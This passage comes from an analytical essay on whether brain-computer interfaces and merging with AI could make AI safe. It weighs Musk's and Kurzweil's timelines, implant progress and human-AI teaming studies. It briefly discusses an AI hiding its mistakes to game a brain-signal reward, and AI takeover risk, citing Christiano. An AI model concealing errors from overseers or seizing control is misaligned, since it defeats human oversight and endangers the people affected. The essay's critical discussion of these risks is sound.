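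Reading the brain has dangers too. Jiang compares an interface with very many electrodes to a "side-channel probe", a device that picks up information its target leaks unintentionally. It might detect a word that someone considered and rejected, or a movement she prepared and then cancelled. Someone can compose a furious reply to her boss in her head and decide not to send it. She would lose that chance if the interface sent whatever it could decode, but much of the delay would return if she had to confirm each message. Erler and Müller ask whether a person would be fully responsible for a harmful command that came from an "automatic" thought, over which she had little control, and they doubt that good design alone can settle this.

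Engineers can guard against some of this by building devices that only read brain signals, as Arbaugh's does, keeping the software on hardware the wearer controls, and requiring explicit confirmation before anything important happens. These precautions are sensible, but they work by keeping the AI at a distance. Someone who thinks closeness makes AI safe can't accept many of them without giving up part of that argument.

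### Teaching AI with brain data

The case that interfaces could help with alignment is stronger when they supply training data instead of commands. Developers already train AI on human ratings, but a rating records only the verdict, not the reasons behind it. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a review of what neuroscience could contribute, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) suggest that brain recordings could also show how people reach their verdicts. They expect the greatest benefit where people find it hard to label or explain what they are doing, as in moral judgements, intuitions about other people, or swerving to avoid an accident.

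Researchers could record people's brain activity while they listen to stories, then adjust a model until its internal states better predict the recordings. They could also train a reasoning model to produce simulated brain activity as a hidden step before it answers. In one encouraging study, speech models tuned on brain scans of people listening to stories improved at tasks that depend on meaning and relied less on the raw sound.

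There is less evidence that brain data makes AI safer. Mineault and colleagues report that an attempt to improve language models with scans of people making moral decisions had no effect, possibly because there was too little data. They knew of no clear case where brain data had helped with a problem directly relevant to AI safety. Because the recordings are noisy, researchers would need at least tens of hours from each person, and ideally hundreds. Brain data also has to be worth collecting when people can simply say what they want, at about 39 bits per second, and only the best recording methods deliver even a quarter of that.

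The term "brain alignment" can make this research sound closer to making AI safe than it is. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) uses it to mean a match between a model and recordings of people's brains, and tests how tuning models towards or away from that match affects their command of language. A model could match the recordings closely and still pursue harmful goals, since a swindler's brain presumably handles grammar much as an honest person's does. Mineault and colleagues themselves warn that copying the brain wholesale would copy human bias and violence. They would rather pick out particular traits, such as the capacity to cooperate.

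Experiments with robots come closer to teaching AI what people want. When someone sees a machine make a mistake, their brain produces an error-related potential, a response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. In *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, Kim (2025) used this response to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past other objects. A decoder estimated the probability that the observer had noticed an error, and the arm received a reward of 1 minus that probability. Kim combined this with signals from the task itself, such as success and collisions.

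With recordings from 12 people, the arm learned about as well as it did from a detailed reward that a programmer wrote by hand, and clearly better than it did from occasional rewards alone. The decoder did only slightly better than chance for some of the people, but the arm still learned this well. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes faster learning with a seven-jointed arm too, though the benefit depended on how much weight the brain signal received.

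But Kim replayed recordings that the 12 people had produced earlier while watching a real robot, so none of them was watching the simulated arm. The experiment therefore shows that a noisy error signal can speed up learning, but not that the arm learned how anyone wanted it to move. The reward is also limited. An observer's brain can respond only to mistakes she notices, so an AI that hid its mistakes would score as well as one that made none. This matters little for a robot arm, but it is a serious problem for a system that understands its work better than the people watching it.

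The pseudonymous writer niplav collected other arguments for interfaces in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a 2021 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the risks of AI. They include passing human values to AI more directly and improving the minds of people who work on alignment. niplav was doubtful, partly because a faster link removes only one of the bottlenecks between a person and an AI. The argument about researchers is more promising, since a cleverer researcher might solve problems that no one can solve now. But it is an argument for intelligence amplification in general, and would apply equally to a drug that made people cleverer.

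In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes an approach that requires no surgery: machines would start out unsure of human preferences and learn about them from what people do. Their uncertainty would give them a reason to let people switch them off, because someone reaching for the switch may have information that the machines lack. Russell remarks that if humans need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line". This suggests trying the alternatives first, though it doesn't refute Musk, since people may need the surgery even if a mistake led to it. Nobody has yet shown that a brain connection would give AI information that it needs for safety and couldn't get from what people say and do.

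### When the AI is part of the person

Musk's most ambitious hope is that the AI will serve the cortex as the cortex serves the limbic system. But the cortex and the limbic system developed together in one body, and neither can survive without that body. An AI layer on a company's servers could outlast its user and work for a million other people at the same time.

A person can want to give up smoking and still crave cigarettes, so joining an AI to a person would not be enough to give the two the same aims. If engineers have to match the aims first, they have to solve alignment before the merger can protect anyone. They could instead build a layer with no aims of its own, something like a better memory. That would be much safer, but it would probably be just as safe in a separate device outside the body.

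In *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, Kitamura (2025) argues formally that a person merged with a machine cannot keep control simply by making the machine more powerful. Kitamura assumes that any processing that decides whether consent is valid must happen in the user's brain. The machine can help her decide only through the information it exchanges with her brain, and her brain can handle only so much of it. Her capacity to give valid consent therefore has a ceiling that depends only on her brain's capacity, however powerful the machine becomes. Kitamura suggests raising the ceiling with brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, but expects larger ones to put the user's identity at greater risk.

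Supporters of merger would reject the assumption behind this conclusion. If Andy Clark is right that an outside object can be part of a person's mind, then processing in the machine can count as her own, and so can the consent. But the machine, like the adviser on Theodore's phone, would become part of her only once she stopped checking it. She would then count as consenting to decisions she had never examined, and it is hard to see how that would protect her.

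Even if merging works and everyone who merges has an AI that is entirely theirs, they would still not be safe from an AI that belongs to nobody, or from one that a rival has left to run alone. Merging would protect them from these only if a person combined with an AI could match an AI acting alone.

### What people add to strong AI

Many experiments have compared people using AI with AI working alone. None of the participants had implants, so the results are only indirect evidence about merging, but they show what a person adds when working with AI through an ordinary screen.

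*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, giving 370 comparisons in total. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

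The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the team outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Teams did worse than the better of the two alone mainly in decision tasks. They seemed to do better at creating things, but only about a tenth of the comparisons tested that.

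The AI in these experiments was far weaker than today's, but later trials have had similar results. Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors written cases that required treatment decisions. Those who could use GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so adding a doctor had no measurable benefit in this trial.

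Bean and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 members of the British public on descriptions of medical problems. Given the full descriptions, chatbots identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control group that used whatever sources it liked, partly because they often left out details that mattered. A chatbot that asked better questions would help them more than widening the link between people and machines, which Musk considers too narrow, because people who don't know which symptoms matter won't report the right ones any sooner through an implant.

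The chatbots in both trials are now well behind current models. If the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found still holds, people add less to the joint result as AI improves, as happened in chess.

Defenders of merger can object that these experiments reward correct answers, whereas people's role in the partnership is to choose its goals. A patient who contributes nothing to the diagnosis still decides whether to have the operation. That is right, and Musk's suggestion that people might act as "a source of will" relies on it. But people usually make such choices over days and can state them in a sentence, so a closer connection may not help much.

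Merging may not help a person and an AI work together better than they would through a screen, though the defender might also argue that it would. Vaccaro and colleagues think teams do well when the person can tell whether to trust her own opinion or the AI's, and that people who are worse than the AI at a task also tend to be worse at judging which opinion to trust. An interface that made the AI's opinion feel like her own would make this judgment harder, because she would no longer know which of the two she was trusting.

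## Which comes first, superintelligence or the brain interface

Even if merging with AI would make people as safe as Musk hopes, it would have to happen in time, because an interface that arrived ten years after a hostile superintelligence would protect nobody. Kurzweil's forecast has no such deadline. He expects people to merge with AI some years after it overtakes them, and that order doesn't worry him.

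### A deadline for merging

Musk's plan can work only if

*I* ≤ *S* + *G*

where

- *I* is the date by which enough people have an interface good enough to protect them,
- *S* is the date when superintelligence arrives, and
- *G* is a period of grace, the time for which people would stay safe beside a superintelligence they had not merged with.

If superintelligence arrives in 2035 and the grace lasts three years, the interface has to be ready by 2038.

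*I* will be later than the date of the first good implant, because the plan needs enough people to have one, and how many is enough depends on the danger. A few thousand people with excellent interfaces might be enough to supervise AI, if supervising it through an interface works at all. Preventing a monopoly on AI would require billions of people to have one. Treating *S* as a single date is also a simplification, since AI may surpass people at mathematics years before it can run a company.

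*G* is the hardest to estimate. In 2019 Musk wanted an interface before superintelligence "or at least not long after it", so he seems to have thought *G* would be short. It could be negative, because an AI might seize control before it was better than people at almost everything. It could also be unlimited, because people would be safe beside an aligned superintelligence whenever the interface arrived, and wouldn't need to merge with AI for protection. So Musk's argument gives a reason to hurry only if *G* is short, and progress in alignment makes the interface less urgent.

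For Kurzweil, a late interface means a longer wait for a better mind. The delay matters to him because he is 78, but anyone alive when the interface arrived would still benefit.

### Kurzweil's own dates

Kurzweil predicts human-level AI by 2029, the link to the cloud in the 2030s and the full effect in about 2045. According to the cover of his 2024 book, AI will become "superintelligent" during the 2030s, so his forecast puts *S* in that decade.

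If superintelligence arrives in 2032 and the first people connect to it in 2036, humanity will have to get through four years without the protection of a merger, or 13 years if protection requires the full merger of 2045. The gap would close only if superintelligence came late in the decade and the interface came early. That is possible on his dates, but it fits badly with his expectation that superhuman AI will help to engineer the interface, because the AI would have to exist first.

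Kurzweil's good outcome therefore probably includes several years in which AI far surpasses people who cannot yet merge with it, which is the situation Musk most wants to avoid.

Kurzweil assures readers that "we will enhance our cognition quickly enough to adapt." He writes this while explaining why he borrowed the word "singularity" from physics. He says that the coming change is too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence, and that their intelligence will grow as it happens. He is promising that people will be able to understand the new world, but he doesn't explain how they would survive a hostile AI before those enhancements exist.

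His better reason is that he already counts phones as part of who we are. If he is right, someone who uses a superhuman AI through her phone in 2032 has begun to merge with it, and the implant she gets in 2036 only improves the connection. In that case, *I* has already passed. Musk agrees that phone users are cyborgs of a sort but thinks their connection is far too slow to keep them safe.

A phone would be a good enough interface if the AI did what its user wanted. Kurzweil's calm about the 2030s therefore depends on somebody solving alignment by then, at least well enough to last until the brain interface is ready, but his timeline gives no date for this.

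### What implants can do in late 2026

According to Forlini (2026), in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, about 26 people were using Neuralink's implant in November 2026, up from seven the year before. Neuralink soon afterwards put the total at more than 30. Its main rival, Synchron, has implanted its device in 15 people without opening their skulls. All of Neuralink's users have severe disabilities, and no company yet sells such an implant in the United States.

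The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given Neuralink permission to start a pivotal trial, the kind of study a regulator uses to decide whether a company can sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement, may be eligible. Neuralink hasn't said how many people will take part or how long the trial will run. Even if the trial succeeds, the company won't automatically be allowed to sell the implant.

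Users of brain interfaces can text their friends, post on social media and play video games without moving. Bradford Smith, the first participant with ALS, types with his interface, and another participant has used one to give Grok a task. These abilities matter a great deal to people who had lost them, but a healthy person with a phone can already do all of these things.

The devices are also no faster than hands. In 2024 Neuralink reported that Noland Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second in a test of clicking squares in a grid. In a grid of 1,024 squares, choosing the right one conveys 10 bits, so 8 bits per second means a correct click every 1.25 seconds. A good typist manages about 10 bits per second.

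Speech implants are in the same range. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS at 62 words per minute, but with a vocabulary of 125,000 words the software got about one word in four wrong. A year later Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, got 97.5 per cent of words right for a man with ALS, who conversed at about 32 words per minute. People usually talk at around 150 words per minute. The faster implant's 62 words per minute is about 5 bits per second, converted in the same way as typing.

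In August 2024, Musk guessed that data rates would reach a megabit per second within five years. Starting from 8 bits per second, that would require 17 doublings, or one every three and a half months. But the guess is ambiguous, because Neuralink said the same year that its implant could already transmit about a megabit per second of compressed recordings by radio. Software turned those recordings into cursor movements worth 8 bits per second. A faster radio would do little for Arbaugh, since nearly all the data the implant sends is electrical detail he never meant to communicate.

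The evidence on durability is more encouraging. Hahn et al. (2025) examined 20 years of recordings from BrainGate, a series of academic trials in which 14 people had received 20 small grids of electrodes. On average, the grids picked up the pulses of neurons on only 35.6 per cent of their electrodes, but that share fell by just 7 per cent over the study. An implant can evidently keep working for years, though it records little neural activity.

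Writing into the brain is much less advanced than reading from it. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues in Pittsburgh gave a paralysed man a sense of touch from a robotic arm by stimulating the part of his cortex that feels the hand, which roughly halved the time he took to complete tasks. The same year Eduardo Fernández and colleagues in Spain stimulated a blind woman's visual cortex through about 100 electrodes. She saw points of light and could recognise some letters. A full merger would have to deliver far more, such as the understanding of a novel.

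Merge Labs hopes to avoid electrodes by attaching specially designed molecules to neurons and communicating with them by methods such as ultrasound, which travels deep into tissue. Ultrasound can stimulate neurons as well as observe them, so in principle one device could read and write. But the skull weakens and distorts the signal, and existing ultrasound methods for reading brain activity detect changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural activity by a second or more. Merge Labs' molecules would have to signal neural activity more directly. If they worked, far more people would accept the device than would accept brain surgery, and this would bring *I* forward considerably.

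### Musk's estimate from 2017

In 2017, Musk estimated that people without disabilities could use a brain interface in eight to ten years, which means between 2025 and 2027. Neuralink took almost seven of those years to reach its first patient. Chad Bouton, who runs the neurotechnology company Neuvotion, told Forlini that the FDA might clear an implant in the next three or four years, which would be 2029 or 2030. Healthy users would have to wait longer, because that clearance would be for patients.

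After that, the number of users has to grow. Neuralink's went from seven to 26 in about a year. If it kept multiplying at that rate, it would reach 10,000 in four and a half years and a billion in a little over 13, around 2040. No surgical product has ever spread that fast. Wait But Why compares interfaces to mobile phones, which cost the equivalent of almost $9,000 in 1983 and belonged to more than half of humanity by 2017. If an implant went on sale in 2030 and spread as quickly as phones did, despite requiring surgery, it would reach half of humanity by about 2064.

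Musk could try to meet his deadline with fewer people, and ten thousand well-placed users by 2031 sounds feasible. But with today's implants, they would move a cursor slightly more slowly than they could by hand, and much better implants would make them the small, powerful group he wants to prevent.

### How fast recording is improving

An implant can decode only the neurons it records, so the number that researchers can record at once is a rough measure of progress. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording gathered 56 studies from five decades and found that this number had doubled every 7.4 years, give or take 0.4. They predicted that it would reach about 1,000 within 15 years. *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (2026) confirms the prediction, since laboratories now routinely record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once.

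Multiplying the number by 1,000 takes about ten doublings (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10). At 7.4 years per doubling, that is about 74 years. A thousandfold gain is only three of the many orders of magnitude that Musk wants.

Later estimates are faster. Stevenson revised his to six years. The neuroscience blog post *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (xcorr, 2021) then fitted several other curves to the electrode data and one to the optical imaging data, and Stevenson responded with new fits.

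| Estimate | Doubling time (years) | Time for a thousandfold gain (years) | Date, counting from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011 | 7.4 | 74 | 2100 |
| Stevenson's first update | 6 | 60 | 2086 |
| Stevenson's 2021 fits | 4.5–5.6 | 45–56 | 2071–2082 |
| xcorr, electrodes, accelerating trend | 3.6 | 36 | 2062 |
| xcorr, optical imaging | just under 2 | just under 20 | about 2045 |

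The estimates for electrodes differ mostly because they use different statistical methods. The usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms and gives every study equal weight. xcorr's method gives more weight to the largest recordings, most of which are recent, so it produces a faster trend. The 3.6-year figure comes from a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking, so if the curve is right, a thousandfold gain will take less than 36 years. xcorr uses the curve to project that researchers will record a million neurons with electrodes by 2045. Stevenson Lab's web page *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording* still gives a doubling time of about seven years. None of these trends would produce a thousandfold gain in the 2030s, when Kurzweil expects the link.

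The quick progress in imaging is harder to use in people. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the record at about a million neurons in the cortex of a mouse. Researchers make the neurons glow when active and watch them through a microscope, usually while holding the animal's head still, a procedure few people would accept for everyday use. They often take only one to 30 images a second, which is too slow to catch individual pulses in many kinds of neuron.

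The comparison in people depends on very few devices. BrainGate's first participant had about 100 electrodes in 2004, and Arbaugh received 1,024 in 2024. The number doubled roughly every six years, close to the rate in Stevenson's first update.

Recording more neurons also doesn't bring a proportional gain in what a computer can infer from them. Stevenson and Kording tested how well the activity of some neurons predicts the activity of another, and found that accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number recorded. On such a curve, going from 1,000 neurons to a million helps only as much as going from one to 1,000. Predicting a neuron's activity is a different task from decoding an intention, and choosing the right neurons may matter more than recording many. Still, there is little evidence that recording a thousand times as many neurons would convey a thousand times as much thought.

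### What could break the trend

The trend could slow down. Every wire pushes brain tissue aside, and light-based methods can be toxic to cells or bleach the dyes that make them glow. Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers may run into physical limits after they can record from 100 million neurons. Those limits would be a bigger obstacle for Kurzweil's nanobots than for Musk's next few implants.

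It could also speed up. xcorr attributes the progress in imaging partly to the makers of phone cameras and telecommunications equipment, who made good light sensors very cheap, and another industry might do the same for another component. Better software can also extract more information from the neurons an implant already records. The speech implants use language models to choose among the words a patient might have meant, which is one reason Card's patient could be understood so well with only 256 electrodes.

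AI may do much more than that. It could design electrodes that damage less tissue, sort the pulses of thousands of neurons and suggest which experiments to run. But it would also speed up AI research, making both *I* and *S* in Musk's inequality earlier. That helps him only if it brings the interface forward by more than it brings superintelligence forward. AI research has the advantage because its experiments can run on a computer overnight, while surgery and waiting slow down work on implants.

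If superintelligence came first and designed an excellent brain interface within months, that would suit Kurzweil's account. In Musk's account, however, the interface is a defence against AI, so people would be asking a separate superintelligence to design the brain implant meant to protect them from it. If they could trust it to do that honestly, they would have little need for the implant.

### How fast AI is moving

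On 5 November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. METR studied internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

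The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other laboratories brought it down to 1.4. The evidence comes largely from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors.

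Even so, the range makes a large difference to Musk's deadline. An advance that would have taken ten years at the old pace would take about nine with a speed-up of 1.1, five with a speed-up of two, and about three and a half with a speed-up of 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human researchers, less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear.

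Paul Christiano gave a more direct warning the following week. He helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). In a takeover, he said, AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will intervene, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even then.

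In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano estimated that if nobody slows AI down, there is perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent. These are one expert's judgements of probabilities that no one can measure. If the chance of superintelligence stayed at one in three every year, which Christiano doesn't claim, the cumulative chance would be about 70 per cent after three years and 80 per cent after four. Superintelligence would then probably arrive before the FDA cleared the first implant for patients.

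Kurzweil's later dates don't give Musk's plan enough time either. If superintelligence took until 2039, the end of the decade Kurzweil gives for it, even the fastest recording trend would still be several years short of its thousandfold gain. Musk would need a long grace period, a sudden breakthrough in interfaces, or evidence that far fewer neurons are enough.

### Slowing AI or hurrying the interface

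Anyone who accepts Musk's inequality has reason to delay superintelligence, develop the interface sooner, or lengthen the grace period through alignment work. Musk doubts that anyone will stop AI and hopes that a faster interface will make merging possible.

Developing brain interfaces faster would take more money, more trials and a regulator willing to accept more risk. Some of this would help patients whatever happens with AI. But haste can also slow progress. After the 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial in 1999, regulators tightened their supervision and investors lost interest, which set the field back for years. A few deaths among healthy volunteers could delay brain implants in the same way.

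Deadlines also make partial progress worth less. If the grace period ends in 2035, bringing the interface forward from 2060 to 2050 does nothing for safety. Musk calls his plan "directionally correct", but moving in the right direction doesn't help if the interface still arrives too late.

He could fairly answer that nobody knows when the grace period will end. Suppose it is equally likely to end at any time between 2030 and 2080. Finishing an interface in 2050 instead of 2060 would then raise its chance of being on time from 40 to 60 per cent. But if the period will end between 2028 and 2040, neither interface would be on time. Work on interfaces therefore protects against AI only if the danger arrives slowly. People should expect less from merging the more they share Christiano's alarm about the next three years.

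Christiano wants AI laboratories to stop improving their algorithms, the methods that get more ability out of the same computers. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He told Patel that the pause should last until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, somebody might steal a superintelligence that the company that built it wanted to hold back.

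Musk's inequality supports slowing AI down, but a slowdown doesn't especially favour merging. A pause to improve security might last a year or two, but one long enough for billions of people to get implants would probably last decades. If governments could hold AI back for that long, alignment researchers would have those decades too, and they might well finish first, since their work requires no operations on healthy people.

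Kurzweil's view supports neither policy. He expects AI to help build the interface, so slowing AI would probably postpone the merger he looks forward to. He would like interfaces soon, but he has no deadline that would justify unusual risks. He also warns that humanity may not survive if it handles the new technologies badly. That could be a reason for caution about AI, but it doesn't depend on whether people merge with AI.

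A regulator might one day have to decide whether to approve an implant that gives healthy people a fast link to AI but causes a serious bleed in one user in 50. If Kurzweil is right, she has time to reject it and wait for a safer model, as she would with any other product for healthy people. If Musk is right and superintelligence is about to arrive, waiting could be more dangerous than approving the implant.

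## What each view counts as success and failure

If the regulator approves the implant and it sells well, Kurzweil and Musk could still disagree about whether it has worked, because they want different things from it.

Kurzweil wants people to live longer and have greater minds. In his 2024 book, he expects them first to stop their bodies ageing and then to enlarge their brains, until their identities are "no longer shackled to what genetics provides". Oreskovic also reports him saying that the point of humans is to "expand who we are". Because he promises this to people now alive, success also requires that they remain the same people after the change.

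He names one failure, a catastrophe such as an engineered pandemic or a chain reaction of self-copying machines. If the point of humans is to expand, a safe world in which nobody's mind grew must also count as a failure, though he doesn't say so.

Musk wants the future to follow human wishes, and the wishes of many people rather than a few. He told Wait But Why in 2017 that things could go wrong if "a small group of people monopolize AI power, or the AI goes rogue". He wanted AI extensions to be available to everyone who wanted one, but he didn't ask everyone to merge.

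Kurzweil's aim has no upper limit, because a mind could always be larger. On the defensive view, merging succeeds once people are safe and in charge, and a further thousandfold gain in intelligence would not make it more successful.

### Five possible futures

In the table, "stated" marks a verdict that Kurzweil or Musk has given or included in his forecast. "Inferred" marks one that follows from his aims.

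| Case | Progress view (Kurzweil) | Defensive view (Musk) |
|---|---|---|
| AI is aligned and nobody merges | Incomplete: people may live longer, but their minds don't grow (inferred) | Success, if many people share control of the AI (inferred) |
| People merge ten years after superintelligence and come to no harm | Success, though the wait has a cost (inferred) | Good outcome, but the plan failed (inferred) |
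| People merge in time, but the machine part does 99.9 per cent of the thinking | Success (stated, in his forecast of the machine part's capacity) | Success only if the human part still sets the goals (inferred) |
| Merging changes what people want | Success, if they remain themselves and the change enriches them (inferred) | Failure, if the AI steered the change (inferred) |
| Only a small minority merges | Incomplete, unless others can soon follow (inferred) | Failure, if the minority monopolises AI (stated) |

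The two views differ most over a future in which AI is aligned and nobody merges. If by 2040 superhuman AI has cured most diseases, does what people ask and answers to elected governments, Musk's safety reason for brain surgery no longer applies, because there is nothing left to defend against. Kurzweil's reason does, since a healthy person would still need a week to read what an AI reads in a second, and would forget most of it. If a larger mind was worth having before, it would be worth having then too, and a trustworthy AI could help design the implant.

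Musk would count this as a success only if "aligned" means more than obedient. An AI that perfectly served one dictator would be aligned with him but would leave everyone else in one of the futures Musk fears.

His worry about uselessness would also remain, because people might have little to do that AI couldn't do better, roughly like the house cat in his comparison. But he called that a good outcome, and someone who gets an implant in order to contribute wants a more capable mind, not protection. That is Kurzweil's reason for merging.

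Musk could reply that nobody would be certain the AI was aligned, so an implant would still be useful as insurance. That is reasonable, but better evidence of alignment would make the insurance less valuable without reducing the value of a larger mind.

A merger that comes ten years after superintelligence, with no harm in between, is close to what Kurzweil already predicts. The delay matters on his view because some people will die before they can merge. About 60 million people die each year, so some 600 million would die in those ten years, minus however many AI medicine had saved.

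If a superintelligence arrived before people had merged with AI, the plan would have missed its deadline by Musk's standard, even if everyone stayed safe. A short period of safety would be weak evidence that the danger was low, just as one safe drive without a seat belt is, but ten years would be better evidence. If the superintelligence could have harmed people throughout those years and didn't, Musk would have to weaken his claim that a separate AI is likely to turn on them.

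#### When the machine does most of the thinking

Kurzweil expects the machine part of the mind to have thousands of times the brain's capacity, so he can hardly call it a failure if that part does 99.9 per cent of the thinking. For Musk, success depends on whether the human or the machine part prevails when they disagree. He expects the AI layer to serve the cortex as the cortex serves the limbic system. But the cortex often overrules the limbic system, as when people diet. People also use contraception to satisfy sexual desire while preventing the reproduction that made the desire evolve. An AI layer might similarly grant human wishes in ways that defeat their purpose.

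Erler and Müller discuss a slower danger, that people who hand over their reasoning will become less able to reason for themselves. They see nothing wrong with letting an adviser manage one's retirement savings. But they think someone who defers to an AI on every serious moral question, and can only repeat its explanations, has failed to develop an important part of herself. If the human part is supposed to set the goals, it especially needs to keep this ability.

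A merged person could also lose access to the machine part of her mind. The philosophers Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, recall science-fiction dystopias in which corporations cut off people's access to their implants. A customer who did 99.9 per cent of her thinking on a company's servers could lose nearly all of her mind by missing a payment.

#### When people come to want different things

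Ordinary life changes what people want, and nobody thinks a father has failed because he enjoys parties less after his daughter is born. Kurzweil expects merging to deepen people's emotions and would probably welcome many changes in what they want. Musk has to be more careful, because an AI could shape people's wishes and then follow them perfectly, leaving people with no real say. Another person could also shape them. Wait But Why warns that a hacker might change someone's vote through her interface without her knowing.

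One safeguard would be to ask people before they merge which changes they would accept, then disconnect them later and ask again. A woman might say that she wouldn't mind caring less about money but would hate to care less about her children. Neither answer is conclusive, because beforehand she doesn't know what the new life is like, and afterwards the AI may have altered her judgement. But if she approved of a change both times, it would be harder to argue that the AI had imposed it on her.

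#### When few people merge

If only a small minority merges, Musk faces the problem he described to Wait But Why, that of a single Superman with a bad character. The danger depends partly on whether the merged people can check one another, so a million rivals in a hundred countries may be less dangerous than a thousand employees of one company.

If only a small minority merged with AI, Kurzweil would probably regard that as a temporary stage. He expects information technology to keep getting exponentially cheaper, so a luxury for a few could soon become ordinary. But that could happen only if the first people to merge don't use their advantage to keep others out. Erler and Müller point out that some people might get little benefit even from a free brain interface, because people may differ in the brain activity it has to capture.

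### Whether the merged person is still you

All these verdicts assume people survive the merger. If they don't, someone else would live the longer life Kurzweil expects, and Musk's merger would replace the people it was meant to protect.

Kurzweil believes that a person is a pattern and not a particular collection of atoms. In *This is your brain on neural implants*, he compares the particles in a body to water flowing through a river. The particles change quickly, while the pattern changes slowly and stays continuous. He concludes that gradually adding nonbiological parts would preserve a person's identity, just as the natural replacement of her cells does.

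Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from Susan Schneider's book *Artificial You*, quotes him as saying that neurons change all their molecules within a month. This is exaggerated, because the DNA in most neurons of the cortex lasts a lifetime. But his argument requires only that people survive having many of their molecules replaced, which they do.

Kurzweil has also raised a serious objection to his own view. In Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), he reasoned roughly as follows:

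1. If a copy took my place, that would be the end of me, however well it impersonated me.
2. Gradual replacement has the same result: a new me and no old me.
3. So gradual replacement would also be the end of me.
4. But my body is replacing itself all the time.

He was left asking whether someone else was constantly taking his place.

The weak point is the assumption that if two processes have the same result, a person survives both or neither. A family can rebuild a house room by room while living in it, or build an identical one across the road and demolish the original. The resulting houses are the same, but most people would say that only the one rebuilt room by room is still the family's old house, because it never stopped standing. If people are like houses in this respect, survival depends on how the pattern continues as well as on what it is.

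#### Schneider's objection

Schneider argues for a similar condition using Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has a brain tumour that could kill him at any moment, so he pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. After the scan, he finds himself still in the machine and still dying. The android has his memories and believes that it is Jake. If having Jake's pattern were enough to be Jake, both would be him, which is impossible because there can be only one Jake.

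She considers adding that a person must follow an unbroken path through space and time, as the man who leaves the scanner does but the android doesn't. This would solve the pattern view's problem of two Jakes, but it would also mean that nobody could survive by uploading their mind from their brain to a computer.

Schneider's example is a good objection to copying a brain, but adding layers to a brain leaves the original in place, so Kurzweil could accept her condition and still say that people survive merging. He would have to give up his hope, reported by TNW (2019), that by 2045 people will be able to back up their brains to the cloud and so become immortal. By Schneider's condition, someone restored from a backup after dying would be a copy.

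Schneider has a different worry about gradual merging, which is that someone may at some point stop being the same person. In *The Future of the Mind*, she imagines someone who gets a chip to improve her working memory, then another to connect her to the internet, and keeps adding enhancements. Schneider told TNW that a few chips wouldn't do much harm, but that drawing the line at 15 per cent of the brain, or at 75 per cent, would seem arbitrary.

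A large change can happen without happening on any particular day. This weakens an argument a defender of merging might make, that there is no line because nobody dies. The argument is that if surgeons replace one per cent of a patient's brain each month, and she survives each operation, she survives all hundred. Similar reasoning would show that a man who loses one hair at a time never goes bald.

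A better reply is that people already survive enormous changes. A newborn grows up to be a physicist, with several times as much brain and no memory of her first two years, and nobody thinks that the baby died. So a mind can grow a great deal without becoming someone else's. Whether it could also grow into a machine depends on what a person is, and Turner and Schneider set out four theories:

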